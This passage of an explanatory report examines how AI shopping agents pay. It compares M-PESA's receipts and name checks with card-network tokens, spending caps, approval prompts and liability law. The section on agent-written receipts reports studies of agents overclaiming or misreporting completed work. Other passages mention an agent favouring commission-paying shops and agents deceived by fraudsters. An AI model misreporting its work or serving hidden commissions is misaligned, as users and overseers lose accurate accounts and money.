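The equivalent danger with an AI agent is that it can access a whole credit line or bank account. Visa describes a system that narrows this access in steps. The user registers a card, proves their identity to the card issuer and creates a passkey, a login stored on their device. Visa then issues a payment token that only one AI agent can use. When the user confirms an instruction with the passkey, the agent requests payment details for a particular merchant and amount.

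Before the payment can go through, Visa checks the agent's request against the user's instruction, then checks the merchant's charge against the agent's request. The second check depends on knowing that the merchant named by the agent is the one sending the charge. This can be difficult because the two messages may identify the same merchant differently, and Visa says there must be a way to link them.

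Users can also set general rules. PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* lists dollar limits, permitted merchant categories and prompts to approve a purchase. Mastercard offers tokens with programmable controls on each transaction. The purchase data it provides includes the basket's contents, a transaction limit and the period when the purchase is valid.

According to PYMNTS, the user's rules load directly into Visa's network. This matters because if only the AI company's software counted the purchases, a fault that made the agent overspend might also break the count. M-PESA has the same separation, since Safaricom keeps the record of balances and the shopkeeper can't edit it.

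A prepaid wallet is a simpler way to limit what an AI agent can spend. Visa accepts prepaid cards as well as credit and debit cards, so the parent planning the family trip could load $5,000 onto a card and give the agent access only to that. The agent could not spend more than $5,000, even if every other control failed. But this limit no longer holds if the card refills automatically from a bank account.

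| Control | What it could stop on the family trip | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token for one AI agent | A thief who copies the token and uses it elsewhere | Anything the family's own agent buys |
| Payment details for one merchant and amount | The $400 for the car going to a firm the AI agent did not name | A lookalike firm that the agent named by mistake |
| Permitted merchant categories | A purchase of gift cards or electronics | The overpriced insurance |
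| Total cap of $5,000 | The purchase that takes the trip over budget | Flights for the wrong weekend |
| Prepaid card with $5,000 | The same purchase, with no need for a separate rule | Flights for the wrong weekend |

A cap also blocks whichever purchase would exceed it, even if an earlier one was worse. Suppose the AI agent buys the flights for $3,000 and then the hotel for $1,800. With only $200 left, the cap blocks both the car and the insurance. The parent avoids the misdirected payment and the overpriced policy by luck, but still has a badly located hotel and nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. If the agent instead buys the car, the insurance and the flights first, for a total of $3,700, the cap blocks the hotel.

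If an AI company held its users' prepaid balances itself, its bankruptcy could wipe them out unless it had to keep their money separate. The trust fund addresses this same risk. Techweez's *New Payment Bill Wants to Force Banks and M-PESA to Open Up* (2026) describes a Kenyan draft bill that would avoid the risk for a new category of firm, which could make payments on a customer's behalf but never hold the customer's funds. An AI company might fit that description, though the bill leaves many details to later regulations.

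### How much a user can lose before noticing

A daily cap limits a user's loss to the cap multiplied by the number of days on which the misuse continues:

*maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone stops it*

With a daily cap of $200, misuse that goes unnoticed for 30 days can cost the user up to $6,000. If the user notices and blocks the agent on the first day, they lose at most $200. Halving the cap therefore reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the time it takes to notice.

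If a $200 daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend $200 just before midnight and another $200 just after, costing the user $400 in a few minutes. Someone who uses three AI agents, each with its own $200 cap, could lose $600 in a day.

A prepaid balance adds a second limit. If the card has $500 on it and does not refill, the user can lose no more than $500, however long the misuse continues. With automatic refills, the loss can again reach $6,000 in 30 days. A limit on each transaction, with no daily or total limit, does not cap the loss, because the agent can make more transactions.

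Lower caps can also block purchases the user wants. An AI agent with a daily limit of $200 can't buy the family's flights. The parent could raise the cap to $3,000 for a day, but the agent could then spend up to that amount on anything that day. Payment details that work only for one airline, one amount and one hour would be safer. The parent could still lose $3,000 on the wrong flights, but the agent could not spend the money anywhere else.

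The calculation works best for theft and runaway spending, which users can recognise once they look at their statement. It is much less useful for misjudgment and divided loyalty. Suppose an AI agent overpays by $5 a day because it favours shops that pay its company a commission. The user loses $1,825 in a year without ever coming near the $200 cap. Every purchase looks normal, so the user may never notice, and "days until someone stops it" has no natural limit.

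### Whose money is at risk

A user's money can be kept out of an AI agent's reach much as it is kept out of a cash agent's. A bank or prepaid card company can hold the money and the card network can enforce spending limits, so the AI company never needs access to the full account. It is harder to give the AI agent a financial stake in the transaction like the cash agent's. If a shop clerk types an extra zero, the money comes out of the shopkeeper's own float, but if an AI agent orders ten pairs of boots instead of one, the user pays for them.

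The closest equivalent of a float would be for the AI company to buy the goods with its own money and charge the user only after the user accepts them. The company would pay for slips, overreach and some misjudgments. If boots it bought didn't fit, it would have to return or resell them. This would be expensive, and some users would reject things they had asked for. It would also help little with nonrefundable flights, because the company would be stuck with rejected tickets and would probably charge users for that risk.

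A cheaper option is for the AI company to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that a third party holds to pay users if the company fails to. The company could also buy insurance. Either would partly answer the objection that an AI agent has nothing to lose, because the agent does not need its own assets if someone has set aside money to cover its mistakes.

The size of the bond would be difficult to set. In the example, the Nairobi shop has 27,945 shillings of e-money left after the deposit and cannot send more than that by mistake without buying more, so the money at stake grows with its business. A fixed bond would not grow with an AI company's business, and the company may run the same software for all its users. If it had a million users with daily caps of $200, a faulty update could in theory misspend $200 million in one day, and a $10 million bond would cover 5% of the loss.

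Insurers would face the same problem, because they usually rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. They could limit the total payout or charge more for agents with a poor record. Higher prices might encourage AI companies to fix faults, but very generous cover could make them careless.

Someone would also have to decide which losses qualify. A payment to the wrong car hire firm or a purchase above the cap would be fairly easy to prove from the records. It would be harder to prove that booking a hotel 40 minutes from the beach was an error, unless the policy or the user's instruction had set a maximum distance. If the AI company made these decisions, the bond would be little better than a voluntary refund. Users would need a right to claim directly from the insurer or the holder of the bond, access to the agent's records to show what went wrong, and an independent body to settle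 disputes.

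## Name checks before payment and receipts after it

A family that wants an insurer or an AI company to pay for a mistake has to show that the mistake happened. For the car on the family trip, that means showing which firm received the $400 and which firm the AI agent had selected. Mobile money customers needed similar evidence and got much of it by text message.

A check before payment, such as a screen with the recipient's name, gives the payer a chance to stop. A receipt arrives after the money has moved, so it can't prevent a loss, but the payer can quickly see what happened. A record kept for disputes may go unread for years until someone contests the payment. M-PESA had receipts and records from the start, but Safaricom did not add a check on the recipient's name until more than eight years after launch.

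### Why the text message worked as a receipt

When a customer made a deposit, Safaricom generated the M-PESA text from its own record of balances, and the clerk could not alter it. Safaricom sent a text to both the customer and the clerk, so neither could easily claim afterwards that the amount had been different. A dishonest clerk could have written a paper receipt for e-money that never left the shop's account, and the customer's only evidence would then have come from the person she was accusing.

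The customer could check the text while she was still in the shop. If it showed 205 shillings instead of 2,055, she could object before the clerk served anyone else. When congestion delayed the texts in Kibera, customers lost this protection and started accusing the clerks.

The text was independent of the shop but not of Safaricom, so if Safaricom's records were wrong, the text would be wrong too. The customer would at least have a copy of what Safaricom had told her.

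The 2014 regulations in the Kenya Gazette made such messages part of the law. Regulation 2 defines "real time settlement" as an instant transfer in which the payer and the payee both receive notice the moment it completes. Under Regulation 35, the payer's notice must give a transaction reference, the payee's details, the amount and the date the money left the account. The payee's notice must give a reference, the payer's name, the amount and, where it applies, the date the money arrived. Providers may not charge for either notice.

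Regulation 29 requires providers to keep records for later disputes. Their systems must produce an accurate and "fully accessible" audit trail, a log that follows each transfer from origin to completion, and they must keep a record of every transfer for at least seven years. Customers can ask for a statement, so someone who has deleted a text can still get evidence of the payment. But the trail covers only the electronic transfer and can't show what the customer and the clerk agreed at the counter.

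A receipt can also reveal too much. M-PESA texts used to give the recipient the sender's full phone number. TechCabal's *How Safaricom’s new M-PESA masked phone number feature will work* (2026) explains that scammers collected these numbers and called people, posing as cash agents, customer care staff or someone who had sent money by mistake. Safaricom planned to start hiding part of the number at the end of March 2026. Radio Generation's *Safaricom rolls out M-PESA update to mask user data in transactions* reports that the date, amount and transaction number still appear. A recipient who needs to know who paid can forward the text to a special number, and Safaricom asks the sender for permission to share their details.

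### Hakikisha's fifteen seconds

Before October 2015, an M-PESA customer saw only the recipient's number before sending money. The name came in the confirmation text, so someone who had mistyped a digit found out after the money had gone. When Safaricom (2015) announced a feature to prevent these mistakes, it said it received an average of 12,000 calls a day from customers who had paid the wrong recipient and wanted a reversal. CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for poor people, reports that such requests had made up at least 60–70% of customer calls to Safaricom's call centre. Its *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers* adds that fear of such mistakes was an important reason poorer customers asked cash agents to make transactions for them.

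Safaricom's answer was Hakikisha (Swahili for "confirm"), which showed customers the recipient's name after they entered a PIN. Sunday (2015) explains in *Hakikisha* that the name came from official records that customers and businesses had registered. Once the name appeared, the customer had 15 seconds to dial 1 to stop the payment if the name was wrong, and the money was sent if they did nothing.

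This design did not work well. Anita Kaunga, a product manager for M-PESA, said in TechCabal's *Safaricom's big fix* that many customers did not know what to do when the name appeared. In another version, according to Safaricom's instructions, customers had 25 seconds to stop a payment by sending any letter or number, and pressing "cancel" would not stop it.

Safaricom eventually replaced the countdown with a choice between "Yes" and "No". The payment went ahead only if the customer chose "Yes", so someone who was confused or looking away no longer sent money by doing nothing. By March 2025 Safaricom was receiving 4,000 reversal requests a day (Keverenge, 2025, *Safaricom says M-PESA’s Hakikisha slashed erroneous transaction reversals by 66%*).

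### Why 12,000 and 4,000 are hard to compare

The fall of two-thirds looks even larger per customer. M-PESA had 21.7 million customers when Hakikisha launched and 34 million in November 2024, so daily requests per million customers fell from about 553 to about 118, or by 79%.

The number of payments grew much faster than the number of customers. Safaricom's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025) gives 37.15 billion transactions for the year, an average of nearly 1,200 per second. Sunday reports that the system could process at most 900 per second in 2015, even after an upgrade doubled its speed. The error rate per payment would therefore have fallen by more than 79%, but the available figures don't allow a good estimate. International Monetary Fund data in FRED's *Use of Financial Services, Mobile Banking* show only 733 million mobile money transactions in all of Kenya in 2013. Payments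 probably did not grow fiftyfold in about 12 years, so the two sources seem to count different things.

We also can't tell from the figures how much of the fall came from Hakikisha. Over those years customers gained experience, and more of their payments may have gone to people and shops they had paid before. The 2015 figure counts calls, while the later one counts requests, which may include some made in other ways. There is no published figure from just before the redesign, so we can't separate the effect of showing a name from that of requiring a "Yes".

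Safaricom could have made a better estimate because it introduced Hakikisha in phases. At one point, about 14 million customers had the new menu and nearly 8 million were still waiting for it. Comparing wrong payments in the two groups would have avoided most of these problems, though it would have tested only the first version.

Hakikisha probably did prevent many wrong payments, because it showed senders the recipient's name while they could still stop the payment. But it works only if the sender reads the name and knows which name to expect. A customer paying a shop, for example, may not know the name its owner registered.

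Wrong transfers also remained common enough for Safaricom to add another step. Techish's *Safaricom now requires users to reconfirm M-PESA recipient number* (2025) reports that some customers had to confirm the recipient's name and also type the number a second time. Some of them disliked the extra work. Typing the number again takes more attention than pressing "Yes", but a customer who copied the wrong number from a piece of paper would copy it again.

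An AI agent could check the name on every payment against the name it expected, without getting tired as a person might. This would catch a payment request that had changed after the agent chose the payee. It would miss the lookalike car hire firm if the agent had already confused the two firms, because both names would be the lookalike's and would match.

### How a ChatGPT Wallet purchase works

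ChatGPT Wallet also asks the user to confirm each payment. It runs inside dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, and takes eligible US-issued cards from American Express, Mastercard and Visa. When a dot is ready to buy, a screen shows the items, the total and the card, and the user approves with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.

The card network issues a payment token only after that, and the token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, Constantin reports.

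OpenAI has therefore started with a default in which no money moves unless the user acts. Safaricom adopted the same default after its first design failed. The biometric check also makes it much harder for a thief, or the AI agent itself, to approve a purchase. It shows that the right person approved, but not that the person read the screen. *Giving agents the ability to pay*, from the payments company Stripe, describes a similar product in which the user can review each request to spend before the agent receives a one-time card or token.

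The approval screen may be temporary, since OpenAI expects users to set limits in advance instead. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the company promises stronger safeguards for that stage, including biometric checks and clear records of what the user authorised. Wagman, who compared an agent that must always ask permission with a faster checkout button, argues that users should no longer have to approve each purchase.

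That argument is strongest for small, frequent purchases such as groceries. It is weaker for the family trip, where most of the work is comparing flights and hotels. An agent that spent an hour on this and then asked the parent four questions would still save them a lot of time. The better reason to doubt approval screens is that people may stop reading them.

### How often people approve without reading

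Software developers have more experience of this than shoppers. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone proves little, because most of the requests were probably safe. A more informative study of 1,053 paid testers replaced the text of one request partway through each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

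The testers were not working on their own projects, and someone about to spend $3,000 of their own money would probably read more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline during sessions is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little at stake throughout. However, those who reached 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start.

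Other research supports this. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants who reviewed an AI agent's actions one by one approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond their instructions (40%). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some users accepted this risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of approval requests in a session.

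A long run of approvals is therefore poor evidence that an AI agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. Visa's Jack Forestell imagines an AI agent offering to stop asking after a thousand approved purchases, but neither the user nor the company could tell how many of those the user had checked.

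### Fewer and better questions

People seem to pay more attention when an AI agent asks them to approve something larger. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This may be partly because plans contain more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests that the parent might do better to review the whole trip once than each purchase separately. Purchases of $3,000, $1,800, $400 and $300 each look affordable on their own, and the problem becomes visible only when a screen shows their $5,500 total beside the $5,000 limit.

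The information in an approval prompt also affects what people approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared several prompts, each with 120 decisions on unsafe requests. Participants approved 55% of these requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a chronological log and 24% with a display that emphasised consequences. The log and the consequence display contained the same facts, and the difference between their results was small enough to be chance, so most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%.

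For the flights, a prompt about consequences would show that the tickets are nonrefundable, exclude checked bags and are for a different weekend from the one the parent named. A prompt that read only "Return flights, $3,000" would be accurate but almost useless. However, an AI agent that had misread the date might not notice the mismatch, and the prompt would then omit it. A separate program should therefore compare the booking with the original instruction.

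OpenAI's longer-term plan is to have users decide at the start, by setting limits. The experiment on permission policies suggests caution about this. In its initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, but the main analysis, which had more people in that group, gave a similar result. Users can't write a rule for a problem they haven't thought of. A parent who has never lost money on a nonrefundable ticket may not think to forbid one, but might object on seeing "nonrefundable" next to a $3,000 price.

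### Why an AI agent should not write its own receipt

After a purchase, an AI agent will usually send the user a summary saying, for example, that it booked the flights with bags included. This summary may be the only account the user reads, but it comes from the party whose work the user needs to check. A clerk's handwritten receipt in an M-PESA shop would have had the same weakness.

AI agents often give inaccurate accounts of their own work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents asked to review sets of files left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analysed user-reported problems and found that 10.3% involved an agent misrepresenting what it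 had done. Because the study looked only at complaints, this figure doesn't measure how often misrepresentation happens in ordinary use.

A misleading report can also rest on real evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported a software fix as "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy, but that result came from the previous version, which lacked the fix. A shopping agent could make the same kind of mistake if it found a genuine airline confirmation from an earlier booking and told the parent that the new flights were confirmed.

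These studies all concern software work or general tasks, and a purchase is usually simpler than a review of many files. The more basic problem is that the AI agent's receipt may repeat whatever error caused the bad purchase. If the agent confused two car hire firms, its receipt will probably name the firm the agent meant to pay. If the insurance payment seemed to fail and the agent tried again, its receipt might list one $300 policy even though the card issuer had accepted two charges.

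The card issuer can create its receipt from the charges it accepted, without relying on what the AI agent reports. The receipt would show two payments of $300 and the name under which the car hire firm took the money. It would be useful for the same reason as the M-PESA text, which came from Safaricom rather than the clerk.

The issuer's receipt normally shows a payment to an airline, but not the travel dates or whether bags are included. The airline's own confirmation should show both, but the user has to receive it directly. If the AI agent manages the user's email and summarises the confirmation, the user is again relying on the agent's report of what it booked.

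### What an independent receipt should show

No single company can write a complete receipt for the family trip. Each line should come from the company that knows the fact first-hand.

| What the receipt should show | Who should supply it | What the parent could discover |
|---|---|---|
| Payee, amount, time and transaction reference | Card issuer | The $400 went to the wrong car hire firm |
| Total spent so far and the limit | Card issuer or card network | The trip has gone $500 over budget |
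| Dates, refund terms and what the price includes | Merchant | The flights are on the wrong weekend, with no refund and no checked bags |
| The user's original instruction | A record that the AI company cannot change | The AI agent should have asked before buying the flights |
| Any payment from the seller to the AI company | AI company, with outside checks | The insurer paid a commission |

The hotel is the hardest case because the parent would have to decide whether 40 minutes from the beach was too far, even if the merchant supplied the address and software calculated the distance. A receipt could bring that decision forward to the day of the booking, when the hotel might still accept a cancellation.

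The Kenyan rules are a good model for delivering receipts. The card issuer and the merchant should each notify the user as soon as the payment completes, through a channel the AI agent can't edit. A shared transaction reference would let the user match the two notices. The seven-year rule is a sensible starting point for the underlying record, but the record should begin with the user's instruction, not the payment. A signed mandate could preserve that instruction and make later changes to it detectable.

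The merchant does not need to see all of it. An airline that knew the parent had $5,000 to spend could charge more. Wagman wants merchants and payment providers to be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing more of the user's private instructions than they need to. M-PESA similarly hides part of the sender's phone number, so the recipient sees enough to recognise the payment and needs the sender's permission to see the rest.

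People can tire of receipts just as they tire of approval requests. Someone whose AI agent makes 20 small purchases a day will probably not read 20 notices. The card issuer could send an immediate alert for large, unusual or nonrefundable purchases and put the rest in a weekly summary. The user would have fewer notices to read, but with a daily cap of $200, misuse through small purchases could cost them up to $1,400 before the summary arrived.

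## When a payment counts as authorised

Complete receipts would let the parent prove that the AI agent booked flights for the wrong weekend, but the bank could still refuse a refund if the law treats the purchase as the parent's own act. Lawyers call such a payment authorised, even if the customer never wanted what the agent bought.

A mobile money payment usually counts as authorised if the correct PIN was entered. AI agents complicate this because the user who gives permission to pay may no longer choose each payment.

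### Permission, instruction, result and attribution

Someone has permission to pay if the customer has given them a working means of moving the money, such as a card or a payment token. The instruction is what the customer asked for, and the result is what the customer hoped to get. Attribution is the legal step of deciding whose act the payment was. When the man in Nairobi sends money to his mother, all four normally agree, but they can conflict in several ways.

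| | Transfer to a mistyped number | Transfer to a scammer | Flights for the wrong weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to pay | The customer's own PIN | The customer's own PIN | A payment token for the AI agent |
| Instruction | Pay the number entered | Pay the scammer's number | Book a named weekend, and ask before buying anything nonrefundable |
| Result wanted | His mother receives the money | A stranger gets back money sent by mistake | A family trip on the right dates |
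| Whose act in law | The customer's | The customer's | Probably the parent's |

An M-PESA customer gives Safaricom the instruction and the PIN together, so Safaricom knows exactly which payment the customer approved. When a user pays through an AI agent, the instruction goes to the AI company instead. The bank can check the agent's token, but it can't check whether the agent did what the user asked.

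### What a correct PIN settles in Kenya

Safaricom can't see who is holding a phone, so it relies on an instruction from the customer's phone line with the correct PIN as evidence that the customer made the payment.

Regulation 28(5) of Kenya's 2014 rules, published in the Kenya Gazette, makes the provider liable for payments made without the customer's knowledge. The provider's contract with the customer can exclude this liability if the provider proves that the customer was at fault in using the service, or shows "at first glance" that the legitimate customer gave the instruction.

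Suppose a thief watches a woman type her PIN, steals her phone and sends 20,000 shillings to an accomplice. She did not know about the payment, so the rule initially favours her. If her contract contains both exclusions, the provider could argue that she should have hidden her PIN, and that a correct PIN from her own phone looks like her instruction. The second argument would work for almost any theft involving a PIN, because a thief's payment and a customer's look the same in the provider's records. She might answer it with other evidence, such as a report of the theft made before the payment.

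A scam victim is in a weaker position. Suppose she believes a caller who claims to have sent her money by mistake, and "returns" 2,000 shillings using her own PIN. She was wrong about the reason for the payment, but she knew she was making it, so Regulation 28(5) does not cover her and the provider does not need to rely on either exclusion. Regulation 38 requires the provider to have a clear way of handling complaints about money lost to fraud, but does not entitle her to a refund.

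If she had read her PIN to the caller and he had made the payment himself, she could at least say she did not know about it. The provider would probably reply that giving out a PIN is a fault. Customers who ask a cash agent to make transactions for them face the same problem, and this arrangement is the closest mobile money comes to using an AI agent. If a customer hands over her phone and PIN to send 500 shillings and the cash agent sends 5,000, the provider's record shows a correct PIN.

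Read literally, Regulation 28(5) might help someone whose AI agent pays while they are asleep, because they do not know about that particular payment. A provider would answer that the customer set up the agent and knew it would spend money. If the agent used a credential the customer had given it, the exclusion for instructions that appear to come from the customer would probably defeat the claim anyway.

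### Britain's refunds for scam victims

Providers have a reasonable case for refusing to refund payments that customers made themselves. They did not hear the scammer's call and cannot easily tell a victim from someone inventing a story to get money back. But they can see signs of fraud that the victim can't, such as a new account that receives money from dozens of strangers and empties within minutes.

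Since October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse consumers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer. The victim's firm and the receiving firm split the cost equally, up to £85,000 per claim. If someone sends £800 to a fake parcel company, each firm would normally pay £400, or less if the customer must bear an excess. This gives the receiving firm a reason to close scammers' accounts.

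The customer still authorised the payment under this rule, but Parliament and the regulator decided that such customers should not always bear the loss. Firms can refuse claims from customers who were grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule does not cover card payments or ordinary disputes with genuine sellers, so it would not help the family with its missing checked bags, because the airline is a genuine seller.

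*Why AI payments could trigger the next consumer crisis* (2025), an opinion article from Payment Expert, argues that the UK scheme and the main US and EU payment rules assume a human is making the decision. If a fraudster deceives an AI agent into making a bank transfer, the user loses money to a scam even though nobody deceived the user. A regulator could treat the agent's mistake as the user's, and the purpose of the rule supports doing so. Until one does, a payment firm has an argument for refusing the user's claim.

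### The US test for debit cards and bank transfers

In the US, the rules depend on how the AI agent pays. Regulation E covers debit cards, electronic bank transfers and prepaid accounts. A wallet that only stores card details is not a prepaid account, so a purchase through it follows the rules for the card charged.

Under the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The consumer loses at most $50 if they report the transfer within two days of discovering it, or $500 if they report it within 60 days, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). Consumers who report later have no such cap. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

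However, a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it an "access device", meaning a card, a PIN or another way into the account. If a parent lends a teenager a debit card to buy $60 boots and the teenager also buys a $400 games console, the parent pays for both. The official comment on the rule gives a family member and a co-worker as examples, and makes the consumer "fully liable" when such a person exceeds their authority. The consumer stays liable for further transfers until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make them. Someone who stops trusting an AI agent should therefore tell the bank as well as the AI company.

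If the $3,000 flights count as unauthorised and the parent reports them within two days, the parent loses at most $50 and the bank absorbs the rest. If the exception applies, the parent loses the full $3,000. The bank might also argue that the parent benefited by receiving valid tickets, even though they were for the wrong weekend.

### Whether software counts as a person

Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so the exception for a person given access may not apply to it.

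But the main definition also uses the word "person". A transfer is unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" starts it. If the AI agent is just a tool, the bank can argue that no other person was involved and that the parent paid using software, as someone might use an automatic bill-payment program. The parent would then have no unauthorised transfer to report.

The alternative is to treat the AI company as the person, since it is an organisation and its software started the payment. The main definition could then apply, but so could the exception, because the parent gave the company access to the account. The parent bears the loss from overreach on either reading.

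The parent's best reply may be that the company never received an access device, because under the card networks' newer systems it receives only a token for a particular merchant and amount. A bank would answer that the definition of an access device includes any "other means of access" and that the parent registered the card for this purpose. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question as open.

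Payments are easier to classify when a thief breaks into the AI company's systems and uses the tokens. They look unauthorised under the wording of the rule, because the thief is a person, has no authority, and did not receive access from the parent.

This casts doubt on Citi's terms, which hold customers liable even for losses caused by hackers. Under the CFPB's comments on Regulation E, neither an agreement nor negligence, such as writing the PIN on the card, can make a consumer liable for more of an unauthorised transfer than the regulation allows. Kenya's rule, by contrast, lets a provider rely on both contract terms and customer fault. Wells Fargo's term, which holds customers liable until they notify the bank, is much closer to the existing exception.

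### How banks and consumer groups read the rules

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note by the US law firm Goodwin, takes the firmest position, describing the law on disputes between users and their banks as largely settled. Users who share their payment credentials with another person or an AI agent bear the consequences unless they have told the bank to end the permission or the bank has broken its own security procedures. Goodwin sees more uncertainty in disputes between users and the companies that provide AI agents.

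Banks' trade groups are more cautious. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' costly mistakes, but asks whether giving an agent access triggers the exception. At a congressional hearing in June, a representative of another group said Congress and regulators should consider what happens when an agent makes a payment without authority. She also asked who the consumer would be in that situation, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Banks would gain if the exception applied, so their uncertainty is more persuasive than a confident claim in their favour would be.

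The National Consumer Law Center (2026), an advocacy group, told the House Financial Services Committee that consumer protection law "plainly applies" whether or not a company uses AI. It opposes exemptions for the industry and wants Congress to watch closely how the law applies to AI agents. This is a good answer to any company that claims its software is outside the rules, but it doesn't help the parent much, because Regulation E can apply in full and still leave the parent liable for the payment.

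The advocates' concern about scams applies to people as well as AI agents. In *Statement for the Record*, written for the Consumer Federation of America, Rust (2026) calls the protection US law gives scam victims "at best thin". The 1978 law gives consumers rights against unauthorised transfers, so a victim who approves a payment faces much the same problem in the US as in Kenya.

### The US test for credit cards

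Regulation Z, which governs credit cards, uses a broader idea of authority. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines use of a card as unauthorised if the person using it is not the cardholder and has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the cardholder receives no benefit from the use. Actual authority is permission the cardholder gave. Implied authority covers what that permission reasonably includes, such as paying the booking fee when permitted to buy a flight. Someone has apparent authority if the cardholder's own behaviour makes others reasonably believe that the person has permission.

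An airline that receives a valid token from an AI agent could argue that the agent had apparent authority, even if the parent had privately told it to ask first. State law decides whether such authority exists, so the answer could vary by state. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* also applies the debit card rule, under which a cardholder who gives someone a card is liable if that person exceeds their authority, until the cardholder notifies the issuer.

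A cardholder owes no more than $50 for unauthorised use of a card, and nothing if the unauthorised user bought online using only the card details.

A card issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation before holding a cardholder liable. The CFPB suggests comparing the purchase with the cardholder's usual shopping and checking where the goods went. These checks can reveal a theft if a thief has boots delivered to another city. They would work poorly if an AI agent ordered the wrong boots from the cardholder's usual shop and sent them to the cardholder's home, because the purchase would look normal.

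Credit cards still give the user more grounds to dispute a payment than debit cards do, because a cardholder can challenge a charge for goods that were not accepted or did not arrive as agreed. Such a dispute is about the goods, so it does not depend on whether the agent had authority.

Businesses have weaker protection. Goodwin explains that state law governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody at the company authorised it. A business that lets an AI agent pay suppliers under such an agreement would rely mainly on its own controls.

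### Whether the user is bound by the purchase

Payment rules determine whether the customer or the bank bears the loss, but separate rules determine whether the customer has a contract with the seller. Even if the bank had to refund the payment, the parent could still have a binding contract with the airline, and the airline might still demand its money.

For decades, US law has allowed software to make contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Every state except New York has adopted the act in some form or matched it closely. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that this rule long predates AI agents that pay. Its drafters had simpler programs in mind, such as ones that reorder stock when supplies run low.

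The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national laws. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system to carry out that action. On the family trip, that person would normally be the parent, even though the AI company built and runs the agent.

Under the model law, the other party also cannot rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. In the flight example, if the airline's AI agent had information that the family needed checked bags and offered a fare without them, the parent could argue that the airline should not be able to enforce the deal. The parent would need evidence that the airline's agent had that information. The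 model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

### How a signed mandate works

Technology companies have tried to solve the evidence problem with mandates, digitally signed records of what a user approved. The best-known design is Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2. An early version used separate mandates for the user's goals, the basket and the payment. The current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds. A checkout mandate records what the AI agent may buy, and a payment mandate records how it may pay. Either can be open, setting conditions for a later purchase, or closed, covering one finished basket.

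Google's *We're Donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* presents purchases made while the user is away as a central addition to this version of the protocol.

AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps. For the family's flights, they would be:

1. The AI agent turns the parent's request into two open mandates, one with conditions on what it may buy and one with conditions on the payment, such as a budget.
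2. A screen shows the parent these conditions. Ordinary code must run this screen, not an AI model, so that the agent can't change what the parent sees.
3. The parent approves with a fingerprint or a similar check, which produces a signature on both mandates. The mandates also name the agent's own cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them. The parent can now leave.
4. The agent chooses flights, and the airline signs a description of the basket.
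5. The agent creates closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. Both contain a code calculated from the airline's description, which would no longer match if anyone changed the basket.
6. The company that supplies the payment details, such as a wallet provider, checks the payment against the parent's conditions and issues a token.
7. The airline checks the basket against the parent's other conditions and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket.
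8. The airline and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the parent is present for the purchase, the open mandates are unnecessary because the parent approves the finished basket directly. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the conditions can ask for the user to come back and confirm.

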